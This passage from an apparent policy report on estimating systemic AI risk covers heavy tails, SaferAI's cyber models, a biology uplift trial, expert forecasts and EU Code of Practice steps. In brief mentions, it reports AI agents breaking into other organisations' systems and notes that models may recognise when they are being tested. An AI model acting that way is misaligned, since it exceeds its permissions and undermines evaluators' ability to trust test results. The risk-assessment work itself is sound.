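Harm to fundamental rights is harder to express in money. The main argument for trying is that courts and regulators already do it. A court that awards €5,000 to someone who lost a job through discrimination has valued that harm in money. An assessor who leaves discrimination out of a total of losses in euros in effect values it at zero, and a developer that relied on that total would spend its whole safety budget on preventing blackouts and thefts.

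However, the method behind the value of a statistical life works badly for rights. It depends on what people would pay, and poor people would pay less because they have less money. By that method, secret surveillance of a poor district would count as less harmful than the same surveillance of a rich one, although the residents have the same right to privacy. Some harms also have no individual victim who could set a price. If faked videos swing an election, many voters may be pleased with the result, but the country has still lost a fair vote. Putting a price on a right also implies that a company may violate it whenever the gain is large enough, which legal rights are supposed to prevent.

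Money seems a reasonable measure of damage to property and of small changes in the chance of death. For harm to rights, it is probably better to report how many people a model could affect, how seriously, for how long, and whether anyone could remedy the harm. The regulator then has several figures that don't add up to one total, so somebody has to weigh them openly.

### Heavy tails

Even with an agreed unit, the average loss can be very hard to estimate if a few huge events account for much of the total. The standard example of such a heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution. It starts at a minimum loss, *m*, and the chance that a loss exceeds a larger amount, *x*, is (*m* ÷ *x*)^*α*. A lower *α* means a heavier tail. The mean is *α* ÷ (*α* − 1) times the minimum loss if *α* is above 1, and infinite if *α* is 1 or less.

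| *α* | Median loss, as a multiple of the minimum | Mean loss, as a multiple of the minimum | Chance that a loss exceeds 1,000 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 2 | Infinite | 1 in 1,000 |

The median loss hardly changes from row to row, so an analyst who has seen only ordinary incidents can't easily tell which row applies. If the mean is infinite, the average of past losses never settles on a value, because eventually a loss occurs that is large enough to pull it up again.

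A small error in *α* can therefore cause a large error in the estimated mean. Suppose an analyst has records of 100 incidents and estimates *α* at 1.1. The standard error, a measure of the uncertainty due to chance, is roughly *α* divided by the square root of the number of incidents, or 0.11. The mean is less than 6 times the minimum loss if the true value of *α* is one standard error higher, at 1.21, but infinite if it is one standard error lower, at 0.99. For catastrophes involving AI, the standard error would be larger still, because there are records of far fewer than 100.

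Taleb (2020) argues that risk managers should study the tail and the largest possible events instead of averages. This approach is awkward for calculating an expected loss, but it suits a risk curve. The chance that a loss exceeds ten times the minimum is about 3 per cent if *α* is 1.5 and 8 per cent if it is 1.1. These chances differ much less than the means do. An assessor can therefore estimate the chance of exceeding a legal floor more reliably than the average loss, if past losses have come close to the floor.

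Experts' judgements of cyber losses show a similar pattern. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change each part of one type of attack. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. One reason is that a probability can't exceed 1, while damage has no such limit.

### What the record of epidemics shows

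There is more historical data on epidemics than on most of the catastrophes that AI laws are meant to prevent. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected estimated death tolls for 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million. The curve they fitted to the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths corresponds to an *α* of about 0.6, which implies an infinite mean.

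Real losses have a limit, since no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb build this limit into their method. They stretch the scale of deaths so that the world's population, 7.7 billion in 2020, lies at infinity, then fit the tail on the stretched scale and convert the result back. This gives a mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. They argue that the historical mean is too low because the worst events possible under the fitted curve haven't happened yet.

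An upper limit on harm makes the mean finite, but the estimate then depends on the limit chosen. If *α* is 0.6, raising the limit tenfold multiplies the mean by about 2.5. The world's population is a firm limit for deaths, but nobody has an equally firm one for the cost of a cyberattack.

The estimate of *α* is also uncertain. Cirillo and Taleb work with its inverse, which they estimate at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52. The mean is finite if the inverse is below 1, which is only 1.2 standard errors below their estimate. To allow for unreliable chronicles, they changed every death toll at random by up to 20 per cent and repeated this 10,000 times. The inverse consistently stayed above 1, but this test doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 25 large epidemics.

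In *Scientific comment on “Tail risk of contagious diseases”*, Corral (2020) found that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits the same data well. He simulated 72 epidemics from it, and the statistics that Cirillo and Taleb had relied on looked much the same for these as for the real ones. He also found that the estimate of *α* rises as the analyst moves the start of the tail towards larger epidemics, so the data don't support any single value.

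This dispute affects the mean less than it might seem. Corral's fitted values imply a mean of about 25 million deaths, but more than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist. Without those, the mean is about 11 million. Cirillo and Taleb's corrected mean for all epidemics above 1,000 deaths is 7 million. The last two means are well above the historical average of 4.9 million, so an assessor who averaged past epidemics would probably underestimate the magnitude.

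### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Heavy tails matter even more if each further loss hurts more than the one before. The economist Martin Weitzman examined this combination in a result he called the "dismal theorem". Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in an uncertain future. His argument has four steps:

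1. An extra euro is worth more to people when they are poor, and its value rises without limit as their consumption falls towards zero.
2. Nobody knows how widely future outcomes could vary. People have to infer it from a limited number of observations.
3. This doubt makes the tail heavier, because the true spread may be much wider than the observations suggest. Even a bell curve, which has a thin tail, turns into a heavy-tailed distribution once its spread is uncertain.
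4. As disasters get worse, their likelihood then falls more slowly than the value of an extra euro rises. The expected value of the guaranteed euro is therefore infinite.

The table illustrates the last step with invented likelihoods. It assumes that an extra euro is worth 100 times as much whenever consumption is ten times lower, which matches the degree of risk aversion Weitzman considered plausible.

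| Consumption falls to | Likelihood | Value of an extra euro, compared with today | Likelihood × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of today's level | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 16,000 | 10,000 | 0.6 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 81,000 | 1 million | 12 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in 256,000 | 100 million | 390 |

Each row outweighs all the rows above it, so the total keeps growing for as long as anyone adds rows.

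Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally. He assumed a minimum level of consumption below which people die, and linked it to a kind of value of a statistical life for society as a whole. If that value is 100 times a person's yearly consumption, the minimum is 1 per cent of today's level. If it is 1,000 times, the minimum is 0.1 per cent. Lowering the minimum from 1 to 0.1 per cent adds the third row of the table, which is far larger than the first two together. The answer is now finite, but it depends on the minimum, which nobody knows.

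### Replies to the theorem

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, rejected the first step, that the value of an extra euro has no limit. If it had no limit, society would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^20. In practice, he argued, societies accept a tiny chance of extinction when removing it would be ruinously expensive. He also showed that a heavy tail produces the result only if the tail is very heavy or people are very averse to risk.

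Weitzman had answered an earlier version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He pointed out that Nordhaus used the same type of utility function in his own climate models, so if it gave absurd results for extreme losses, those models were in doubt too. He added that economists estimate the damage from extreme warming by extending curves they chose for mild warming. Curves that give similar estimates for small changes in temperature can give enormously different ones for large changes. An assessor of AI models would make the same mistake by multiplying the damage from a one-hour blackout by 720 to estimate the damage from a month without power.

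Other economists argued that an infinite value for the first euro doesn't oblige anyone to spend everything. Once society has set some money aside, the next euro is worth less, and at some point it makes sense to stop. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepts the mathematics but notes that it assumes society can move money into the future with certainty. If a policy only makes disaster less likely, the value can again be infinite. Millner thinks the objection to the utility function succeeds, but that society must still answer the ethical question of how bad a catastrophe is.

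Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, looked for the theorem's infinite mean in three widely used models of the climate and the economy. They ran each model 100,000 times and examined the tail of the estimated damage from emitting more carbon dioxide. Two models had thin tails, and the third had a tail heavy enough to fit the theorem when they gave the distant future a lot of weight. They also examined 2,786 published estimates of this damage and couldn't rule the theorem out.

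The theorem therefore does little to justify spending without limit, but it is a good reason to check how much an estimate depends on its worst case. Nordhaus describes a practical way to do this, using the example of a planner who decides how far from a fault line people must build. The planner first considers only earthquakes with a yearly chance of at least 1 in 100, then repeats the analysis with cutoffs of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. If the safe distance hardly changes, the planner can ignore rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, the result depends on the chosen cutoff. An AI developer could repeat its estimates in the same way and publish how much they changed.

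### Harm that spreads, lasts or would have happened anyway

Cirillo and Taleb warn against comparing deaths from epidemics with deaths from car accidents. One crash rarely causes another, but each infected person can infect several more. If each person infects two others, a single case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection, compared with about 58 if each person infects 1.5 others. A model that helped someone make a pathogen slightly more contagious could therefore increase the total harm many times over, and it would be almost impossible to estimate that total from the harm to the first victim.

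Irreversible harm can continue indefinitely, so the estimate of its magnitude depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the assessor marks down future harm. Suppose a hacker uses an AI model to steal and publish the genetic data of a million people, who cannot replace their genomes as they could a stolen bank card. If misuse of the data does €100 million of harm a year, a leak that someone could undo after two years would cost about €200 million. A permanent leak would cost about €3.3 billion at a discount rate of 3 per cent and €10 billion at 1 per cent. Weitzman made the same point about climate change, where the effects of today's decisions are hard to reverse and reach far into the future.

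An AI model may also just add to harm that people would have suffered anyway. Murray and colleagues therefore estimate how much damage each type of attack would do with little or no use of AI, and measure how much AI adds. If a criminal gang would steal €10 million a year without AI and steals €18 million with it, the relevant figure is the additional €8 million.

This comparison can mislead if several models offer the same help. Suppose two companies sell equally useful models and the gang could use either. If one company withdrew its model, the gang would still steal €18 million, so each company could truthfully report that its model adds nothing, even though the two models together add €8 million. A regulator needs the joint figure to see how serious the problem is, and the figure for a single model to see whether restricting that model alone would help.

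### NotPetya, CrowdStrike and earlier plagues

Comparing an estimate with past disasters can show whether it is at least plausible. For cyberattacks, the usual comparison is NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in June 2017. The commonly cited figure of $10 billion in damage is a rounded, unaudited estimate from a White House assessment, which a former official confirmed to the magazine *Wired*.

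In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. Parametrix, a company that analyses such outages for insurers, estimated the direct losses at $5.4 billion. That estimate covered only the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, so it left out smaller firms, public bodies and most companies outside the United States. The two totals cover different groups of victims, so we can't use them to tell which event was worse.

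Both events show that a single piece of software can cause losses of several billion dollars, through contagion in one case and common exposure in the other. Neither depended on AI, so they don't show how much a model would add to the damage. An attack of similar reach may also cause larger losses than the CrowdStrike figure, because CrowdStrike helped its customers recover, while an attacker would try to prevent recovery. Much of the loss came from interrupted business, which might not count as property damage under the state laws.

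The closest records for estimating mass deaths are those of epidemics, but even their death tolls depend on how the assessor counts. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the Antonine plague, which struck the Roman Empire from 165 to 180, killed about 7.5 million people, or 3.7 per cent of the world's population at the time. The same share of today's population would be about 283 million. Modern medicine would probably reduce that number, while air travel would spread the disease faster. Someone who used an AI model to design a pathogen could also choose its properties to kill, so even a perfect record of natural epidemics would be an uncertain guide to a deliberate epidemic.

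## Estimating the likelihood of an incident

The usual way to estimate how often something happens is to divide the number of past cases by the number of years. Nobody is known to have caused a pandemic or a long regional blackout with the help of an AI model, so this method puts the likelihood of these events at zero, which is plainly too low.

If no incident has happened in *n* years, the 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, a rule of thumb that statisticians call the rule of three. It assumes that incidents occur independently at a constant rate *r*. The chance of seeing none in *n* years is then *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. After three years without an incident, the bound is one incident a year. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 a year would take 3,000 years without an incident.

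Counting more models lowers the upper bound on the incident rate per model, but not on the total rate. If ten models each go three years without an incident, that makes 30 model-years, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 10 per model per year. Ten models at that rate would cause one incident a year between them, which is the same bound we get by treating the ten as a group that has gone three years without an incident.

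The rule also assumes that the rate stays the same. Developers replace their models every few months and change the safeguards, so three years without an incident with weaker models are poor evidence about the next year. Attackers change too. Unlike a flood, a hacker looks for the weakest point in a network and moves on when somebody repairs it. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to encrypt and steal its victims' data and now increasingly just steals it. An analyst who counted only the older type of attack would see a decline that had little to do with better safety.

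### Breaking an attack into parts

Analysts can instead divide an attack into parts and estimate each one separately, since there may be some evidence about the parts even if nobody has observed the whole. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out such a method. They work at SaferAI, a research organisation that specialises in AI risk management. For deliberate attacks, their calculation comes to

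*yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success*.

Without its last term, the formula gives the expected number of successful attacks a year. Suppose 20 groups are able and willing to attack a regional power grid, and each tries once every two years, which makes ten attempts a year. An attempt has five steps, and each step has a 1 in 4 chance of success if the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance of completing all five is about 1 in 1,000, so the expected rate is about one successful attack a century.

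Now suppose an AI model raises the chance of success at each step from 1 in 4 to 1 in 3 and doubles the number of attempts. Together, these seemingly modest changes raise the expected number of successful attacks more than eightfold, to about one every 12 years. An analyst can also use the estimate to see which term to target. If one step is much harder than the others, a safeguard that stops the model from helping with that step may reduce the risk more than several general safeguards.

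Multiplying the average chance of success at each step can give a badly wrong answer if the steps are connected. Suppose half of the attackers are skilled and have a 45 per cent chance at every step, while the other half have a 5 per cent chance. The average at each step is still 25 per cent, but the average chance of completing all five steps is about 1 in 108. This is about nine times higher than multiplying the averages would suggest, because the attackers who succeed at one step are mostly the skilled ones, who are more likely to succeed at the next. Murray and colleagues therefore ask for the chance of each step given that the attacker has completed the one before.

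### SaferAI's nine cyber models

The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Divide each scenario into the four terms of the calculation and the steps of the attack.
3. Estimate the "baseline" risk, with little or no use of AI, from past attacks and published statistics.
4. Choose indicators of what AI models can do, such as benchmark scores.
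5. Ask experts how each term would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing values at random from the experts' ranges many thousands of times.

In December 2025, SaferAI published nine cyber risk models built in this way. They cover attacks ranging from deceptive emails sent by amateurs to sabotage of infrastructure and spying by the most capable states. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench consists of 40 competition-style hacking exercises, and BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

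Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. For each term at each level of AI capability, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. A model with ten terms and five levels of capability requires 50 estimates per round, so the panel covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms.

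The panel's answers show how hard the task was. Ideally, an expert far from the group's view should give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between the width of each expert's range and their distance from the average. It ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

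For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by giving a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, five descriptions of cybersecurity specialists and asking it to answer as each of them. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the two groups' figures for the increase in total risk differed in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps because the same model produced all their answers.

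In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI models of late 2025 than without AI. The largest increase was for deceptive emails sent by amateurs. Which of the four terms contributed most to the increase varied by scenario. In some, AI mostly added attackers, and in others it mostly made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

The estimated risk fell in the two exceptions, ransomware attacks on large firms and espionage by leading states. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. SaferAI calculates the mean of a quantity by adding the lowest value, four times the best guess and the highest value, then dividing by six. If the best guess is 10 attackers and the range runs from 4 to 100, the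 mean is 24. If the range runs only from 4 to 16, the mean is 10. Part of the fall in risk may therefore come from the simulated experts' overconfidence.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They leave new defences out of their models and assume that attackers have full use of the AI model's abilities. It would be easy to relax this assumption by adding a term for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. If that chance were 1 in 5, only a fifth of the added risk would remain, at least for attackers who couldn't turn to another model.

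### Bayesian networks and probabilistic risk assessment

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each factor is a point and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Every point has a table with the probability of each outcome for each combination of its causes. SaferAI stores its scenarios as Bayesian networks. Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's method with an earlier proposal that Jackson co-wrote, which instead uses a network to represent the whole situation, including defences, and to estimate the probability that a cyber threat crosses a limit set by a regulator.

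Such a network can show that better defences lower the value of a given capability, which a fixed sequence of steps tends to hide. But it can require many estimates. A point with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, such as the one in which attackers find a flaw, defenders repair it, and attackers look for another.

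Nuclear engineers use a related method, probabilistic risk assessment. They work back from a failure to its possible causes, or forward from a fault to its possible consequences. Both approaches depend on a fairly complete list of what can go wrong, which nobody has for a general-purpose AI model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from a systematic list of the model's features, which covers its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its means of acting on the world, and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors look for dangers in each feature and in combinations of features, then trace how the model could lead to harm, working both forward from the model and backward from the harm.

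The adapted method replaces exact probabilities with bands of likelihood that span orders of magnitude. In Murray and colleagues' account of SaferAI's method, the probability of a harmful scenario is the chance that the capability exists, multiplied by the chance that someone misuses it if it does, multiplied by the chance that harm follows. With invented chances of 1 in 2, 1 in 50 and 1 in 10, the result is 1 in 1,000. This formula is easier to fill in than a chain of ten steps, but most of the difficulty is in estimating the last two numbers.

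| Approach | Starting point | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's scenario models | A particular attacker, target and method | A range of yearly damage for that scenario | Nine scenarios leave most of the risk uncovered |
| Bayesian network for a risk limit | The factors, including defences, that lead to a serious threat | The probability of crossing the limit | The number of estimates grows very quickly |
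| Adapted probabilistic risk assessment | A systematic list of the model's features | Bands of risk, with the assumptions written down | There may be more scenarios than anyone can analyse |

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list unsolved problems, several of which affect all three approaches. Most current risk models treat their terms as independent, which is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is usually good at others. Estimating the dependencies is laborious, because five terms form 10 pairs and ten terms form 45. The risk models also describe a single moment, while attackers and defenders adapt from month to month. A total built from a few scenarios is probably a lower bound on the risk, whereas showing that something is safe requires an upper bound.

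The most basic problem is that nobody can check the results. Insurers can compare a flood model with past floods, but there have been no AI catastrophes. Analysts can still vary each input and see how much the answer changes, which shows where better evidence would matter most. They can also build several models on different assumptions. If two models give different figures for yearly damage but rank three safeguards in the same order, a developer can still use the ranking. However, models can produce the same result because they share a mistake, so agreement is weaker evidence than a record of correct predictions.

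### How test results change an estimate

Developers test what their AI models can do, and analysts can feed the results into a probability model. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new AI model can carry out a difficult step of a cyberattack. A capable model passes the relevant test 90 per cent of the time, and an incapable one passes by luck or a shortcut 10 per cent of the time. The chance that the new model has the capability rises to 69 per cent if it passes and falls to about 3 per cent if it fails.

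A failed test is reassuring only if a capable model would have passed. Workshop participants worried that models may recognise that they are being tested, and testers may not find the best way to use a model. If a capable model passes only half the time, there is still a 12 per cent chance that a model that fails has the capability, four times the earlier figure.

Using a model's capability to estimate the likelihood of a real attack is harder. SaferAI's experts had to judge how much an attacker would gain from a model that could solve a particular exercise, with no data linking the two. Neither benchmark measures how well a model can deceive people, though several scenarios depend on that.

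### A randomised trial with 153 novices

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by measuring uplift directly, comparing people who have an AI model with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The team recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off.

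The trial's main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. But with so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

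Hong and colleagues then pooled the results for all five tasks, an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this type, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for one of the core tasks, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

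The researchers estimate a ratio of 1.32 for completing the three core tasks. Multiplying the 1.42 across three tasks would give 2.9, which is too high because people who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at the next, with or without AI.

The yearly chance of a successful attack depends on how many people try and how likely each is to succeed. The trial helps estimate only the chance of success, and only for novices. Suppose two novices a year seriously attempt a biological attack, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly chance is then 2 in 10,000. If the trial's ratio applied to the whole attack, AI would raise this to about 3 in 10,000, or 5 in 10,000 at the top of the interval. If AI also led ten people to try instead of two, the yearly chance would be about 14 in 10,000. Hong and colleagues couldn't measure AI's effect on the number of attempts,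 because they recruited the participants and told them what to attempt.

The participants' situation also differed from an attacker's. They had a fully equipped laboratory, which would help, but they had a fixed deadline and no one to ask, while a determined group could take years and recruit a specialist. The trial didn't measure how much AI would help someone who already has training, and it tested models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since surpassed. It is good evidence that those models had not turned ordinary novices into capable virologists, but much weaker evidence about how likely an attack is today.

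### Expert forecasts

Experts can combine this kind of evidence with what they know about attackers, and asking them conditional questions is often useful. Murray and colleagues cite work by Righetti and Halstead that starts from a hypothetical trial result. If AI increased by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza, how much more likely would an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist become? An analyst can prepare the answer before anyone runs the trial.

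In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters to estimate risks under different conditions. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell to about 0.4 per cent if there were also safeguards on models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

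Most of the experts expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but tests suggested that one had already done so by 2025. Taken literally, their forecasts then imply a risk of 1.5 per cent a year. But an expert who learns that a model passed the test years early might conclude that passing it matters less than it had seemed. The mistake about timing is a reason to be wary of experts' forecasts about AI progress, but it doesn't show whether their estimates of epidemic risk are too high or too low.

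Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. One can check this for elections or the weather, but hardly for catastrophes. Suppose someone gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. If that figure is right, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them happens within the year, and if the true figure is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 99 per cent. A year without a disaster is therefore little help in telling an accurate forecaster from one who is wrong by a factor of ten. Jackson and colleagues add that it is an open question whether people with a strong record on general forecasts can judge technical matters, such as how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack.

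When experts disagree, the way an analyst combines their answers can matter more than any single answer. If eight experts say 1 in 10,000 and a ninth says 1 in 100, the median is 1 in 10,000 but the mean is about 1 in 800. The ninth answer accounts for almost all of the mean, but the median would stay the same however high that answer was. SaferAI's simulation gives each expert equal weight and so behaves like the mean. In its results for the human panel, the average increase in risk was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. A published estimate should include the spread of opinions, because a regulator may want to know whether one expert has a reason that the others missed.

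### Errors in the argument itself

Doubt about the analysts' reasoning, which multiplied the estimate for the rare risk of a million deaths by eleven, affects all of these estimates too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express it in a formula. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

*P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)*.

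A risk report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument holds. Suppose a developer reports that the yearly risk from a model is 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning contains a serious flaw, and a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million. Most of that comes from the possibility of a flaw, so even if the developer refined its main calculation until it gave 1 in a trillion, the overall risk would only fall to about 10 in a million.

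Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They write that an argument can fail because the underlying theory is inadequate, because the model built from it does not fit the case, or because someone made a mistake in the calculation. Even though lives depend on the arithmetic, hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong.

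For AI, the weak point is probably the model of how an attack would happen. If the theory has a 99 per cent chance of being adequate, the attack model 90 per cent and the calculation 99 per cent, there is a 12 per cent chance that at least one is inadequate. If the risk in that case is again 1 per cent, the overall risk is more than 1 in 1,000, and the reported risk of 1 in a million has almost no effect on it.

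Physicists faced this problem when critics worried that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40. Nobody can be that sure of an argument in physics, and arguments about hackers are even less certain. A court reviewing such a figure would learn more by asking how the argument behind it could be wrong than from the figure itself.

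If an estimate of the risk is middling, an error in the argument behind it could just as well mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But if an argument puts the risk at 1 in a billion, an error is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher, because there is very little room below that figure and a great deal above it. For the same reason, the possibility of error should somewhat weaken a claim that catastrophe is almost certain.

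A second, independent argument can make error less likely, which is how Ord and colleagues answer the objection that every reassurance is worthless because error is always possible. In the developer's case, if a separate argument for the same conclusion also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both would fail together 1 time in a million, and the overall risk would fall to about 1 in a million. But independence is hard to achieve. If both arguments rely on the same capability tests, and the second has a 1 in 2 chance of failing whenever the first does, the risk is still about 6 in a million. This is a good reason to have outside experts repeat an assessment with their own tests instead of checking the developer's calculations.

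### What small incidents reveal about large ones

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents, AI models that act by themselves through software tools, had broken into other organisations' computer systems. These incidents were far smaller than the disasters the laws describe, but they give some idea of how useful near misses are for estimating the likelihood of a disaster.

The intrusions are useful evidence about small incidents. An analyst who had assumed that an agent would almost never enter a stranger's system without permission should now give that step a much higher probability. Even a few cases considerably narrow the range of plausible rates. If there had been exactly five in a year, the 95 per cent interval for the yearly rate would run from about 1.6 to 12, which is imprecise but excludes a rate as low as one a century.

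The count of intrusions is much less useful for estimating how often large incidents happen. Suppose 300 intrusions occurred in a year and all were harmless. By the rule of three, the chance that any one intrusion turns into a catastrophe is below about 1 in 100. At 300 intrusions a year, that still allows up to about three catastrophes a year. A year without a catastrophe gives the same bound even if we know nothing about intrusions, so counting more harmless intrusions in that year doesn't lower it.

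To go further, an analyst has to make an assumption about how harm grows. One option is to fit a heavy-tailed curve to the sizes of small incidents and extend it to large ones. If ten incidents a year cost at least €100,000, a Pareto curve with an *α* of 1 implies one incident of at least €1 billion every 1,000 years. With an *α* of 0.5, it implies one every ten years. A few small incidents aren't enough to determine *α*, and a catastrophe may not follow the same curve. For example, someone who wants to black out a city has different aims from an agent in a misguided break-in, and has to complete later steps that the agent never attempted.

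The better option is to use each incident to revise the estimate for the step it bears on. In the grid example, an intrusion is evidence about the chance of getting into a network, but not about the chance of keeping the power off for weeks. It may also be evidence about safeguards, if investigators can establish which failed and which stopped the agent.

Estimating the likelihood of an incident takes detailed reports, which are scarce. Jackson and colleagues note that near misses are poorly documented, and that incident databases often record that something happened but not which abilities the AI system used or how much a person contributed. Developers also change their safeguards after an incident, so last year's rate may not apply this year. Reports could also increase because more companies are looking for intrusions, even if the risk hasn't increased.

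### The charge of false precision

Critics of quantified risk object that numbers based on so many guesses look more reliable than they are. Ziosi and colleagues point out that scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different fields or divide up a budget. Several participants in the workshop doubted that more detailed models were worthwhile with the data available. Added detail can make an estimate worse, because each extra step multiplies in another poorly supported number. A developer can also adjust its assumptions until the total falls below a limit, and a reader who sees only "0.04 per cent a year" cannot tell that this has happened.

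The usual reply is that decisions imply a probability even if nobody writes it down. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large trials to draw on when they warned against its launch. When someone has to choose, and doing nothing is one of the choices, they have to rely on rough probabilities from expert judgement. Suppose a safeguard costs €10 million a year and would make a blackout that kills 100 people less likely. If a regulator values preventing each death at €5 million, decides on costs and benefits alone, and turns the safeguard down, they are acting as if it lowers the yearly chance of the blackout by less than 2 percentage points.

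The reply is correct, but it establishes less than supporters of quantification sometimes suggest. The regulator needs to know only whether the reduction is above or below 1 in 50. If experts' estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200, the safeguard isn't worth its cost on any of them, so the regulator doesn't have to decide which expert is right. If the safeguard cost €10,000 a year, the break-even point would be 1 in 50,000, and it would be worth buying on all of them. At €500,000 a year, the break-even point would be 1 in 1,000, which is inside the range, so the decision would depend on which estimates are right. If analysts publish the whole range and the assumptions that produce its two ends, readers can see which of these situations they are in, which they can't do from a single figure, even one given to two decimal places.

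## Deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable

Once a developer has estimated the likelihood and magnitude of a harm, somebody has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it sets no limit on either likelihood or magnitude. The Code of Practice leaves the first decision to the companies that sign it. Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them to the AI Office and then has to follow them.

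### From a scenario to a decision

The European Commission's text sets out four steps for each systemic risk that a signatory has identified:

1. Under Measure 3.3, the signatory models the risk, starting from its scenarios and working out how the AI model could lead to harm.
2. Under Measure 3.4, it estimates the probability and severity of that harm.
3. Under Measure 4.1, it applies the criteria in its framework, with a safety margin, to determine whether the risk is acceptable.
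4. Under Measure 4.2, it goes ahead only if the systemic risks are acceptable.

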